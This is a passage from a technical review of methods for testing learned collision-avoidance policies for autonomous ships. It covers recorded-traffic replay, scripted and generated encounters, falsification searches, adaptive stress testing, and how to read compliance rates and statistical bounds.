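| Western lanes | 8% | 11% | 5% | 56% |

The figures are the share of runs with a collision. In both lanes, the reinforcement-learning policy collided slightly less often than the imitation policy in replayed traffic but far more often in reacting traffic. It also strayed more than ten times as far from the recorded tracks, by the benchmark's measure. It probably avoided the replayed ships by leaving the routes they used, which stops working when every other ship does the same.

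The smaller increases for the imitation policy are harder to interpret. If a ship running the policy has a small probability of making a dangerous mistake, replacing its competent neighbour with a copy of the policy roughly doubles the chance of such a mistake in a two-ship encounter. The collision rate could therefore double even if the policy is no worse at interacting.

Copies of one policy also represent human crews poorly. They share blind spots, and if they train together they can learn habits that no officer would recognise, such as both turning to port. Rule-following simulated ships would be a useful alternative, but Pham and colleagues leave them to future work. *COLSim, a simulator for Hybrid Navigation Acceptability and Safety* (Clement, Chaffre and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that combines AIS replay with autonomous agents. For now, it seems sensible to run the same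 encounters with both kinds of traffic and look closely at any policy whose ranking changes.

Replay matters less in the anchorages, where most ships are stationary. In one anchorage, 89% of the imitation policy's collisions were with anchored ships.

### Encounters written by hand

The oldest method is to write a few standard encounters, usually one for each rule. An expert sets the starting positions, courses and speeds, runs the policy and inspects the tracks. The tests are easy to explain and repeat, and a failure shows which rule is involved. Regulators and developers can also agree on a fixed list in advance.

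Lists of test encounters have usually been short. Porres, Azimi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms*, reviewed 132 papers on ship navigation and collision avoidance from 2010 to 2020, most of which proposed hand-designed optimisation methods. Of these, 86 tested their algorithm in simulation on between one and 12 scenarios, three used a real or model boat, and the rest reported no testing. Four out of five considered only one target ship.

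Larsen and colleagues tested their learned policy fairly thoroughly by that standard. They wrote three encounters: a head-on meeting, a crossing from starboard and a crossing from port. They ran 100 episodes of each, varying the target ship's starting angle and course by up to 5° either way. The policy behaved correctly every time.

This shows that the policy had learned the standard manoeuvres, although even a perfect score is consistent with a small failure rate. But all 300 runs were close variations on three situations, none of which involved overtaking, a third ship or rough weather. In the crossing from port, the own ship is the stand-on vessel, but the researchers designed their reward around Rules 14 to 16, which do not cover that role. They warned that the behaviour might not carry over to more complex situations. They then ran the policy among recorded traffic in three areas around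 the Trondheim Fjord, where it followed its path and found ways through the traffic, but they published example tracks rather than compliance rates.

### Varying the geometry systematically

An evaluator can instead describe encounters with numbers and test combinations of their values. Five numbers describe any meeting of two ships on steady courses: their two speeds, the angle between their courses, how far apart they would pass, and the time until they do. A program picks a value for each, places the ships where they would be closest, and moves them back along their courses to find their starting positions. For A and B, the values are 12 knots, 12 knots, 90°, zero and 15 minutes.

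A run that starts in the middle of an encounter never triggers Müller and colleagues' give-way rule, so the policy satisfies the rule whatever it does. With their seven-minute horizon, the run has to start more than seven minutes before the predicted collision.

This method covers awkward geometries that an expert might not think of, including those near the boundary between a head-on and a crossing encounter. It also shows where failures begin. If a policy handles crossing angles up to 110° but fails at 120°, the evaluator can test more angles between the two.

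The main drawback is the number of combinations. Ten values for each of the five numbers give 100,000 encounters. JaxNaviSim can advance about 22,400 ship-steps a second on a consumer graphics card while running the policy, so at 100 steps per encounter they would take about seven and a half minutes. A third ship adds four more numbers and raises the total to a billion encounters, which would take more than seven weeks. Evaluators then have to sample at random or use a search that concentrates on likely violations.

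A grid also gives every combination equal weight, including ones that rarely occur, so a 3% failure rate on a grid does not mean the policy would fail in 3% of encounters at sea.

### Taking encounters from AIS records

Unlike a grid, AIS records show which encounters happen and how often. Pham and colleagues turned a year of records into test episodes. They interpolated the reports and cut the tracks where ships entered or left one of eight areas. Each episode starts as the recorded ship enters an area, and the goal is where that ship anchored or left. They then removed corrupted tracks, chose cargo ships and tankers as the ships to control, and replayed the other ships around them. This produced about 83,000 episodes in the anchorages and 386,000 in the lanes and intersections.

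The encounters include the clutter of a real port, which few people would write by hand. But the records omit vessels without a transmitter, such as many small craft, which are among the hardest for a crew to deal with. The anchorage scenes also exclude vessels under 30 metres. Data were missing for part of 31 days, and the simulator cannot register collisions with ships while they are missing from the record.

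Cleaning the data can remove interesting cases too. Pham and colleagues, studying ships passing through an anchorage, dropped any track more than 1.3 times as long as the straight line between its ends. This filter removes aimless wandering, but it may exclude ships that made a long detour to avoid another ship.

The most important gap is that the records contain few close calls, which also limits imitation learning. A policy can therefore do well in recorded traffic without ever having to make an emergency manoeuvre. JaxNaviSim measures arrivals and collisions but not compliance with the COLREGs, so its results don't show which ship should have given way.

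### Generating new encounters from recorded traffic

Researchers use generative models to try to produce more dangerous encounters than the AIS records contain while keeping the realism of recorded tracks. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (Sun, Zhao and Fu, first published in March 2026) presents one such method. It uses a year of tracks from an area of the Singapore Strait about six kilometres by four, with 1,094 northbound tracks and 2,310 southbound.

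Their generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each track into 100 numbers and learns to rebuild the track from them. Changing these numbers slightly produces a new track that resembles the original. A calibration step then shifts and stretches the new tracks to match the average path and spread of the real ones.

The second stage turns single tracks into encounters. The program takes 192 generated tracks from each flow, pairs every track in one flow with every track in the other, and shifts their timing by up to five minutes either way. That gives about 774,000 candidates. It keeps a pair if the ships come within 0.05 nautical miles (93 metres) of each other, their courses and speeds predicted a close pass no more than ten minutes ahead, and the geometry matches the intended type of encounter. For overtaking, it pairs tracks from the same flow.

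An evaluator can make these encounters more or less dangerous by changing the thresholds. The method also produces curved approaches through a real channel, which a grid of straight courses would miss. But the generator creates each ship separately, so neither responds to the other. Some of the original crews were probably turning to avoid another ship, and the model can reproduce the turn without that ship.

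The default settings do not fit every specification either. In each encounter, the window for judging collision avoidance starts only 100 seconds before the closest approach. Müller and colleagues' give-way rule allows 135 seconds from the start of an encounter for the turn alone, so an evaluator using that rule would have to widen the window. Sun and colleagues have checked that the encounters look plausible, but they leave expert review and tests with a navigation system in the loop to future work.

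### Measuring coverage

A large number of test runs does not guarantee variety. One way to measure variety is to divide the possible encounters into cells and count how many contain at least one test. If the cells are 10° wide, there are 36 for the direction in which the target lies and 36 for its course, or 1,296 combinations. Larsen and colleagues' three encounters, each varied by 5° either way, can fall in at most 12 of them, less than 1%, and running 10,000 episodes instead of 300 would not have raised that limit. Many of the other cells contain ships that are moving apart and need no test, so the encounters cover a larger share of the cells that need testing, but still a small one.

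Sun and colleagues measure variety by geographical coverage. They draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the generated tracks and divide its area by that of the rectangle around the real ones. Their generator scores 98% on one route and nearly 100% on the other, compared with 71% and 62% for a standard variational autoencoder. This is a weak measure of variety, since a few tracks near the edges could fill the rectangle and leave the middle empty. The calibration step also stretches the tracks to match the real spread, which directly raises the score. Without calibration, the scores fall to 84% and 89%.

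Their plots of the encounters are more informative. They show that the angle between the two courses clusters near 90° for crossings, near 180° for head-on meetings and near zero for overtaking. This confirms that the labels are right, but also suggests that few encounters fall in between, where a policy has to decide which rule applies.

Rule coverage needs its own measure, because an encounter can look dangerous without triggering the rule under test. Engagement is the share of runs in which a rule's triggering condition occurred. Müller and colleagues report 78% compliance excluding vacuous runs, in which the condition never occurred, and 96% including them, which implies that a give-way rule applied in only about a fifth of their random encounters. An evaluator should report engagement separately for each rule, since a test set full of crossings may contain almost no overtaking.

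No single number is enough to measure how well a test set covers the encounters a vessel may face. Cells show which geometries are missing, engagement shows which rules the tests don't exercise, and a comparison with local AIS records shows whether the tests resemble the traffic the vessel will meet. All three depend on which quantities somebody chose to measure, so a set that fills every cell for angle and speed could still contain no current, fog or third ship.

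### Keeping training and test encounters apart

A policy can do well on its training encounters by learning what works in those particular cases. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, the evaluator has to test it on encounters not used in training.

An evaluator can split recorded traffic into training and test sets in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion. Pham and colleagues trained on January to September and tested on October to December. That shows whether a policy still works in later traffic, but the same ships return to the port and may follow nearly the same tracks. Sun and colleagues split their tracks by vessel, so no ship appears in both sets, but all the tracks come from the same small area. Neither split shows how a policy or generator would perform in another port, which would require holding out an entire port.

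Encounters from a grid need similar care. If the program assigns them to training and testing at random, almost every test encounter will closely resemble one in the training set. Holding out a whole block, such as all crossing angles between 60° and 80°, is a harder and more useful test.

Developers can also bias test results in a policy's favor without training on the test set, if they use it to choose among the many versions that training produces. Pham and colleagues originally chose the version with the highest arrival rate on the test set. They later repeated the comparison, choosing versions on October data and reporting results only on November and December data. Arrival rates fell by just 0.19 percentage points on average, so the original results hold up. The choice of version can matter much more. For one reinforcement-learning method in one anchorage, the chosen versions collided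 in 28% of episodes and the final versions in 52%.

The researchers also reconsidered the limits on turning and braking in their safety layer. Using October's data and a rule fixed in advance, they selected the setting with no special limits, which cut collisions in November and December to between 0.3% and 0.9%. They had originally preferred a stricter setting, with 1.2% to 3.3%, because they thought the loosest ones were too permissive for large ships. They were probably right, but the October data could not have shown this because the training, selection and test encounters all ran in a simulator that allowed the same unrealistic manoeuvres. To catch that kind of error, an evaluator needs to repeat the final tests in a second simulator, with a motion model fitted to the actual vessel.

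## Searching for encounters that break the rules

A well-trained policy may break a rule in only a few of the encounters on a grid or in a year of AIS records, so most simulations reveal nothing new. Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the tested system violates its specification. The search program uses the result of each simulation to choose the next, so it spends more time on encounters where the policy comes close to breaking a rule.

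### The search loop

The search program proposes an encounter, simulates it with the policy steering the own ship, and computes the robustness score, which is the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the rule. It then proposes another encounter that is likely to score lower, and repeats this until a score is negative or it reaches its limit on simulations. A negative score means the run violated the rule, and the recorded run is a counterexample that anyone can replay and inspect.

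The program needs only the score, not the network's weights or the equations of the ship's motion, so the same search works on a learned policy, a hand-designed planner or a closed-source commercial product.

Müller and colleagues test a learned policy. They begin each search with random starting positions for the two ships and a random goal for the own ship. The program then varies the target ship's acceleration and angular acceleration at each of 80 steps of 15 seconds, so it searches over 160 numbers that describe 20 minutes of steering. It runs at most 320 simulations for each set of starting positions and stops at the first violation. That is few simulations for 160 numbers, but the program only has to find an encounter with a negative score, not the worst one.

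Each training round added 16 new encounters from the search to a pool of 1,024 training encounters and removed the oldest. An evaluator can run the same search on a finished policy.

### Making the rule apply before trying to break it

The ordinary robustness score of an "if A then B" rule guides the search poorly because it counts only the larger of two values, the margin by which a run misses the trigger (A) and the score of its response (B). If a run misses the trigger by 3 seconds and its response would score +5.8, the run scores 5.8. A slightly different encounter that misses the trigger by only 1 second also scores 5.8, so the program cannot detect that it is getting closer to triggering the rule.

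Müller and colleagues therefore minimise a quantity J that has two stages:

J = ρ_in + M, if the rule did not apply

J = ρ_out, if it did

Here ρ_in and ρ_out are the input and output scores of interface-aware STL, and M is a constant large enough to rank any run in which the rule applied ahead of every run in which it did not. The search therefore first brings the ships into an encounter and then looks for a poor response. With M at 1,000, a search might produce the values 1,040, 1,005, 12 and finally −9.3, the score when the own ship turns 12° instead of the required 20°.

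When the researchers ran their ordinarily trained policies on encounters from these searches, a give-way rule applied in 66% of the runs, compared with 21% on random encounters. The searches had targeted other policies, so encounters found against one policy can be useful for testing another.

### Why the target ship must keep the rules

If the program can steer the target ship without restriction, it can easily cause a collision by aiming at the own ship and following its every turn. A fast enough target will succeed against any policy, so the collision is not evidence that the policy made a mistake.

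Müller and colleagues therefore make the target ship carry out its own duties. In their crossing and overtaking encounters, the target is the stand-on vessel, so the simulator keeps its speed and heading constant throughout the encounter. In a persistent head-on encounter, the target turns about 20° to starboard within 75 seconds, holds that course for another 75 seconds and takes 75 more to return to its original course. The search program controls the target's movements only until these duties begin.

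A target vessel that follows the rules can still create an impossible situation if the last turn it is free to make puts it on a collision course at very short range. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that showing a set of rules can always be satisfied is hard, even with simplified ship motion. An evaluator can check a doubtful counterexample by fixing the target's track and searching over the own ship's manoeuvres instead. If the search finds a manoeuvre that satisfies the rule, the policy could have complied. If not, the counterexample is weak evidence against the policy.

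A search limited to target ships that follow the rules also misses some realistic encounters, because real crews sometimes break the rules. Like replayed traffic in which the other ship always gives way, it cannot test what a policy does under Rule 17 when the give-way vessel fails to act. To test this, the evaluator should let the target break only its duty to give way and still require it to sail predictably, for example by holding a steady course and speed.

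### Evolution strategies, swarms and annealing

Müller and colleagues compared three general-purpose search methods, all of which treat an encounter as a list of numbers.

The first, an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by score and moves the centre of the distribution towards the lowest-scoring ones. It also learns which numbers to change together, so it suits problems where the numbers interact strongly. For example, if the low-scoring encounters combine an early turn with a higher speed, later batches will tend to vary both at once. But 160 numbers have more than 12,000 pairwise relationships, far too many to estimate from 320 simulations, so in this study the method probably gained most from moving the centre.

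Particle swarm optimisation keeps a group of candidates, each with a position x and a velocity v, and updates them in every round:

v ← wv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v

Here p is the best position this candidate has found, g is the best any candidate has found, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the constants w, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each influence. The candidates start spread out, which helps when failures lie in several separate regions, but the pull towards g can gather them all in one region. The simulations within a round can run in parallel, as with an evolution strategy.

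Simulated annealing changes a single candidate at random. It always keeps a change that lowers the score, and it keeps a change that raises the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). The temperature T falls during the search. A change that raises the score by 2 seconds has a 61% chance of being kept when T is 4, but less than 2% when T is 0.5. Accepting some bad changes early lets the search escape from a region that contains no violation. The method is simple to set up, but each simulation depends on the one before, so a single search cannot make much use of parallel computing.

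The choice made little difference to Müller and colleagues' training, since the resulting policies had compliance rates within a percentage point of each other. This is only indirect evidence for an evaluator, who would want to know how many distinct violations each method finds with the same budget.

A more elaborate search may not beat random sampling. In *Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels*, Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues (2025) looked for small changes to a route that would make a vessel follow it badly. They tested conventional waypoint-following software, not learned policies, on a simulated tanker and two underwater vehicles. They ran three versions of an evolutionary search and a random search 30 times each, with 10,000 simulations per run. The performance of the evolutionary searches depended on the vessel, so an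 evaluator starting on a new vessel should include a random search with the same number of simulations.

### Estimating the scores of untested encounters

If a simulation is slow, it is worth spending more computation on choosing each test. One way to choose tests is with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the scores of tested encounters to give each untested encounter a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ. The model assumes that similar encounters have similar scores, so σ is small near a tested encounter and grows with distance. Under a common rule, the next test is the encounter with the lowest μ − κσ, where κ is a constant such as 2.

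Suppose the model predicts a score of +6 for one encounter, with a standard deviation of 2, and +8 for another, with a standard deviation of 5. Subtracting two standard deviations from each prediction gives 6 − 4 = 2 and 8 − 10 = −2. The program tests the second encounter because this value is lower, even though its predicted score is higher. The second encounter is far enough from those already tested that a violation remains plausible.

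Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, applied this idea to a conventional, non-learned collision-avoidance system for a small, fast vessel. They wrote STL requirements for safe distance, mission completion and COLREGs compliance. Their method runs simulations until it finds a violation or until the model reaches a chosen level of confidence that the whole range of encounters satisfies the requirement. Both outcomes occurred in their case study, and some of the violations would have been hard to find by hand or by brute force.

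A result about the whole range is more informative than an ordinary search that finds no violation, but it depends on scores changing smoothly. A learned policy might turn to starboard for a target 10° off the bow and to port for one at 11°, and the score could then drop sharply between two tested encounters. Adding tests near the boundaries between encounter types makes sense because such switches are most likely there. The method also works best with few variables. It suits the five that describe two ships on steady courses, but not the 160 in Müller and colleagues' search.

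### Training a second agent to cause failures

The methods above search for low scores, whereas Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most likely failure. They argue that in many settings some failure can almost always be reached, such as another car swerving into one's lane too late for any driver to avoid it. They developed the method for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which was not a learned policy either.

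In adaptive stress testing, a second agent learns by reinforcement learning to control the disturbances, such as the other vessel's steering or the errors in the sensors. Its reward has three parts:

- while the run continues, log p(x | s), where p is the probability of the disturbance x in the situation s;
- if the run ends without a failure, −d, where d is how far the run was from a failure;
- if the run ends in a failure, a large fixed reward.

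Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure has the highest total. The penalty −d helps the agent early in training, before it has caused any failures to learn from.

The agent can react to the own ship as the encounter unfolds, and once trained it can be used from many starting positions. But the training is laborious, and Müller and colleagues note that it must be repeated for each system tested.

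In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel used the method on an earlier version of the navigation system of milliAmpere 2, a small passenger ferry in Trondheim. The planner is hand-designed. It keeps the ferry on a fixed path and avoids other vessels only by changing speed, with a top speed of 1.2 metres per second. Once a second, the agent set the speed and heading of a fast boat and added errors to the ferry's estimate of the boat's position.

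In 50,000 simulated crossings, the agent caused 4,493 failures, or 9%. A failure meant that the ferry had entered a diamond-shaped region extending 22.5 to 32.5 metres from the boat, which allows for the size of both vessels and a safety margin, so the hulls did not have to touch. A second version of the agent, which could not observe the simulator's state and chose only the random seed for each step, caused 4,035 failures in the same number of crossings. This is encouraging for evaluators who have to test a product without access to its internals. However, the study did not compare either version with random disturbances, so it is unclear how much the learning contributed.

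### Two target ships against one own ship

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) gave one agent control of two target ships. In a co-simulation, separate models of the hull, engine, rudder and other parts run side by side and exchange only their inputs and outputs, so a supplier can provide a component without revealing its code. The agent observes only part of what is happening, so the researchers gave its network a memory of earlier observations.

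The own ship used a simple hand-designed system that orders half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard when it detects a threat. It responds only to the target ship with the highest risk score. The researchers knew about this weakness beforehand, so the study mainly tests the search method.

To keep the traffic plausible, the agent sets waypoints for the target ships instead of steering them directly. It places up to five waypoints for each ship, limits each change of direction to 30°, and chooses the next waypoint only when the ship comes within 300 metres of the current one. Its reward favours interception courses early in the run and smooth tracks later. The target ships have no collision avoidance and aren't required to follow the COLREGs.

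Each training run covered 10 million steps, or at least a million simulated voyages of up to ten steps each, and took an average of 5.4 days on 64 processor cores. The first trained agent caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic cases on which it had trained, and four repeat runs gave between 64 and 69. These counts measure how well the agent exploits a known weakness when traffic is free to break the rules, not how often the own ship would collide at sea.

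The researchers then changed the own ship's response from a starboard turn to a port turn. The same agent caused only 19 collisions in the 100 cases. After another 10 million steps of training against a mixture of both versions, it caused collisions in 55 of the 100 cases against either version. Most of the apparent safety gain from turning to port had come from the agent's lack of practice against the new behaviour.

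The same thing can happen whenever developers retrain a learned policy. The old counterexamples are still worth running to check whether known failures have returned, but the evaluator also needs to run a fresh search against the new version. Lee and colleagues' differential method compares two versions more directly by running both in parallel and searching for likely events in which the new version fails and the old one does not.

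### How searches go wrong

A search can return thousands of copies of one failure. In most of the failures from Vatle and colleagues' early searches, a boat rammed the stationary ferry. They then counted a collision only if the ferry was moving. This removed the copies, but it also excludes any case in which the ferry stops in a bad place, such as directly in front of a boat that has no time to turn. A narrower rule would exclude collisions with a stationary ferry only when the boat had enough time and room to avoid it.

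The number of failures is a poor measure of how many distinct faults a policy has. An evaluator can group the counterexamples by encounter type, starting geometry and the own ship's actions, then replay a few from each group. If nearly all fall into one group, the next search should penalise encounters similar to those already found. Müller and colleagues add some variety by drawing separate starting positions for crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters.

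Implausible traffic is harder to deal with, because an odd encounter can still reveal a real fault. In one of the ferry failures, a boat heading west turned sharply south towards the ferry seven seconds before the collision. At its final speed of 4.59 metres per second, the boat would cover about 32 metres in that time, while the ferry could cover at most 8.4 metres. The ferry's planner could only change speed, so it had little chance of avoiding the collision.

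In another failure, the ferry was caught between two boats and planned to pass behind one of them, which was turning quickly and blocked the way. The boats behaved strangely here too, but the ferry updates its information about the traffic only every four seconds, and that information was 3.6 seconds old when they collided. A reviewer who rejected the whole run as unrealistic might overlook the slow updates.

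Searching for likely failures did not prevent these manoeuvres, partly because Vatle and colleagues set the reward for a failure high enough to outweigh any accumulated improbability. The agent therefore gains from causing even a very unlikely collision. The probabilities can also be misleading. They come from normal distributions that the researchers chose, with the one for heading centred on the boat's initial course. An order z standard deviations from the centre lowers the log-probability by z²/2. Staying three standard deviations off course for seven seconds therefore lowers it by 31.5, while staying one off for a minute lowers it by 30. This makes a violent last-moment swerve almost as likely under the model as a slight, steady deviation. Fitting the probabilities to recorded tracks, including how long crews hold a course, should produce more believable failures.

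Errors in the simulator can also produce false counterexamples, because a search for low scores will find flaws in the motion model as readily as bad decisions by the policy. The boats in the ferry study had much simpler dynamics than the ferry, so it would be worth checking whether a real boat could turn that sharply. An evaluator should also repeat each important counterexample with a shorter time step and in a second simulator. If the failure disappears in either test, the simulator is probably the cause. If it persists in both but disappears when the starting position moves by a few metres, it may be a real failure limited to a narrow range of encounters.

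A search can exploit flaws in the score it is trying to maximize. Nylænder and colleagues measure how erratic a path is by dividing the length of each part by the distance between the original waypoints. If the search moves two waypoints farther apart, the score rises even when the vessel sails straight between them. A second objective, which keeps the changes small, limits this effect but does not remove it. Replaying the highest-scoring runs is the easiest way to find such problems.

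### When a search finds nothing

Sitorus and colleagues, summarising earlier work on safety validation, write that a system is deemed safe if a finite search finds no failure or if its estimated probability of failure is low enough. Their own results show that the first condition is too generous. In one of their 100 cases, where the own ship was much faster than both target ships, two of the three learning algorithms they compared found no collision. The third found one by sending a target ship in at a much larger angle and finishing with a sharp turn. Yet that algorithm had the worst average of the three, causing collisions in 52% of cases, compared with 67% and 65% for the others. An evaluator who used only the best algorithm would have missed this failure.

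In two other cases, no algorithm found a collision because the target ships could not reach the own ship. One pair was too slow or too far away, and the other pair's tracks did not cross the own ship's in a way that allowed a collision. These results are therefore not evidence that the own ship's system works. Similarly, if a search using Müller and colleagues' two-stage objective never got past the first stage, the rule never applied and the policy has not been tested on it.

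An evaluator can test whether a search can find failures by running it on a policy with a known fault, such as an early version from training or one whose turns are limited to 15° when the rule requires 20°. If the search misses that fault, its failure to find others is very weak evidence that there are none.

If the lowest score was +0.5 seconds and still falling when the search's budget ran out, more simulations are needed. If it levelled off at +10 seconds from many different starting points, that is better evidence for the policy, though only for the kinds of encounter the search could produce. Neither result gives a failure rate, because the program chose encounters for their low scores rather than for how often they occur at sea.

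## Reading the scores: what a compliance rate means

A compliance rate is the share of recorded runs that satisfy the specification. It depends on the policy, but the tester's choice of encounters and the number of encounters that trigger a rule can also change it substantially. Müller and colleagues tested the same learned policies on two sets of encounters and calculated compliance with and without vacuous runs, in which no rule applied.

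### The same policies under different tests

The researchers trained some policies on random encounters (the ordinary policies) and others on encounters from one of their three search methods (the counterexample-trained policies). They repeated each of these four kinds of training with ten random seeds, which fix the network's starting weights and the other random choices in training. They then tested each of the 40 policies on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 adversarial ones from the searches. The table gives averages over the ten seeds, with a range where an entry covers all three search methods.

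| | Ordinary, random encounters | Counterexample-trained, random encounters | Ordinary, adversarial encounters | Counterexample-trained, adversarial encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all runs | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| Engagement (a rule applied) | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Compliance when engaged | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Mean score when engaged | +10.9 s | +15.2 to +16.8 s | −2.1 s | +19.2 to +20.7 s |
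| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% | 30.6% | 26.3–27.4% |

A run violates the specification only if a rule applied and the policy broke it, so three of these rates are linked:

share of runs with a violation = engagement × (1 − compliance when engaged)

For the ordinary policies on adversarial encounters, this gives a violation rate of 0.661 × 0.641 ≈ 42.4%, which matches the 57.6% overall compliance. On random encounters it gives 0.210 × 0.217 ≈ 4.6%, slightly more than the 4.3% in the results. The product of two averages can differ from the average of the products, and the fact that it is higher here suggests that the seeds with higher engagement also complied better.

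The 95.7% is therefore high mainly because no give-way rule applied in 79 of every 100 random runs.

### What training on counterexamples gained

When a rule applied, the counterexample-trained policies broke it about half as often as the ordinary ones on random encounters (10 to 11% versus 21.7%), and less than half as often on adversarial encounters (27 to 28% versus 64.1%).

The result on random encounters is more convincing than the adversarial one, because the ordinary policies had trained on exactly that kind of encounter and the counterexample-trained policies had not. The counterexample-trained policies had the advantage in the adversarial test, because its encounters came from the pools they had practised on. Memorisation is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since each of those 30 policies had supplied only about a thirtieth of the test set, but they had all practised on similar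 encounters. A search aimed at the ordinary policies would probably produce violations in more than 42.4% of runs.

The gain almost disappears when counted over all random runs. The ordinary policies violated a rule in 4.3% of runs and the others in 3.4 to 3.7%, a difference smaller than the typical variation between seeds. The counterexample-trained policies broke the rules half as often when engaged, but they were engaged more than 1.5 times as often.

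Some policies had higher engagement than others, even though all of them faced the same encounters. Engagement depends partly on the policy, since the own ship's steering affects whether an encounter lasts the full minute that the rule requires. Müller and colleagues take the higher engagement as a sign that these policies interact with other vessels as the COLREGs intend. But it may instead reflect longer runs. A run ends when the ship arrives, so a policy that arrives less often has more time to meet the target ship.

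Compliance when engaged compares the policies on different subsets of the encounters. An evaluator can avoid this by first simulating each encounter with the own ship heading straight for its goal, and noting whether a rule would apply. Every policy is then scored on all the encounters in which one would. A ship that turns early enough to keep any rule from applying counts as a success instead of being excluded from the rate.

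### What it cost

The counterexample-trained policies reached the goal in about 45% of random runs, against 75.1% for the ordinary ones. That drop would be a serious drawback for a commercial vessel, though the test probably exaggerates it. Start and goal are about ten kilometres apart, and each run lasts at most 20 minutes. At 10 metres per second, the top of the normal speed range, a straight passage takes nearly 17 minutes, which leaves just over three for giving way. Some of the unsuccessful runs probably just ran out of time, and a tester could check this by extending the limit.

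In the remaining runs, the ships' safety zones touched, which also ends the episode. The published results combine the two outcomes, although a late ship and a near collision are hardly comparable.

The difference in arrivals shrinks to about four percentage points in adversarial encounters. The ordinary policies' speed advantage seems to depend on the other ship rarely getting in the way.

The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking. Dividing the violation rate by the arrival rate gives 5.7 violations per 100 arrivals for the ordinary policies and 7.3 to 8.1 for the others. An operator who cares about violations per completed voyage could reasonably prefer the ordinary policies, while one who cares about what happens when another ship is on a collision course could just as reasonably prefer the others.

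It is also unclear whether training on counterexamples made the policies better at giving way or only more cautious. To find out, a developer could train several versions with each method, using different penalties for breaking a rule, and plot compliance rate against arrival rate. Higher compliance at the same arrival rate would be a real improvement. The experiment provides only one point on that plot for each method.

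### Why the average score can mislead

In this experiment, a higher average robustness score did not mean better compliance. When the counterexample-trained policies went from random to adversarial encounters, their average score rose from 15–17 seconds to 19–21, while their compliance when engaged fell from about 90% to 72%.

This can happen because the scores cluster. On random encounters there is a peak near −20 seconds, close to the −23.3 seconds that a ship scores for not turning at all. Müller and colleagues attribute this peak to runs in which the policy attempted no manoeuvre and carried on towards the goal. In many of the failures, then, the policy did not respond at all, and larger margins in the successful runs can easily hide these failures in the average.

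*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) shows a similar pattern in learned policies for a robot arm that pushes a bowl. The specification restricts the arm's height whenever the arm makes contact. Runs without contact score around 80 and runs with contact score around zero, so an average of 40 would describe almost no run. A histogram is no harder to produce than an average, and it shows the clusters.

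### What a perfect score supports

The learned policy that Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues tested in three scripted encounters succeeded in 100 out of 100 episodes of each. If a policy's true failure rate is p, the chance of 100 runs without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

A policy with a failure rate above about 3% would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, so after 100 failure-free runs the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%. For n failure-free runs, the bound is roughly 3/n. An evaluator therefore needs about 3/p failure-free runs to support a claim that the failure rate is below p.

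Vacuous runs, in which the give-way rule never applies, do not count towards a claim about giving way. When the rule applies in 21% of runs, each useful run takes nearly five simulations on average.

| Claimed failure rate when a rule applies | Failure-free engaged runs needed | Simulations needed at 21% engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,400 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 14,300 |
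| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 143,000 |

A fast simulator can easily reach these numbers, but trials on the water cannot. Failure rates also need to be converted into time at sea. A ferry that has to give way ten times a day and fails 1 time in 1,000 would break a rule about once every 100 days.

A single failure raises the requirement from 3/p runs to about 4.7/p, and two failures raise it to 6.3/p. The Clopper–Pearson method covers any number of failures. It finds the highest failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would have a 5% chance of occurring. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the method to learned policies whose internals are hidden, lists what makes the runs independent: the tester draws each starting state and all random disturbances afresh, and resets the simulator completely between runs. Repeating one encounter 3,000 times in a simulator without randomness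 provides no more evidence than running it once. On the water, runs on the same afternoon share the weather, the crew and the state of the sensors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

The phrase "95% bound" is ambiguous. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. This is the lower end of a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The one-sided bound, the kind used above, is 86.1%. Either is acceptable if the test report states which one it uses.

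According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing two policies with success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each, at 5% significance and 80% power.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A policy that fails 3% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing all 100 runs in a test. If a developer tests 20 such policies, there is a 62% chance that at least one will pass and can be submitted. The final version therefore needs to be tested on a new set of encounters.

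The 3% bound for the scripted head-on meeting applies only to meetings within a few degrees of the script, in a calm sea with perfect sensors.

### Variation between training seeds

Two policies trained with the same code and the same reward can behave quite differently. Among the ten ordinary policies, compliance when engaged averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. Each policy had about 2,100 engaged runs, so random variation in the sampled encounters would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points. Nearly all the spread comes from real differences between the policies, which running more encounters would not reduce.

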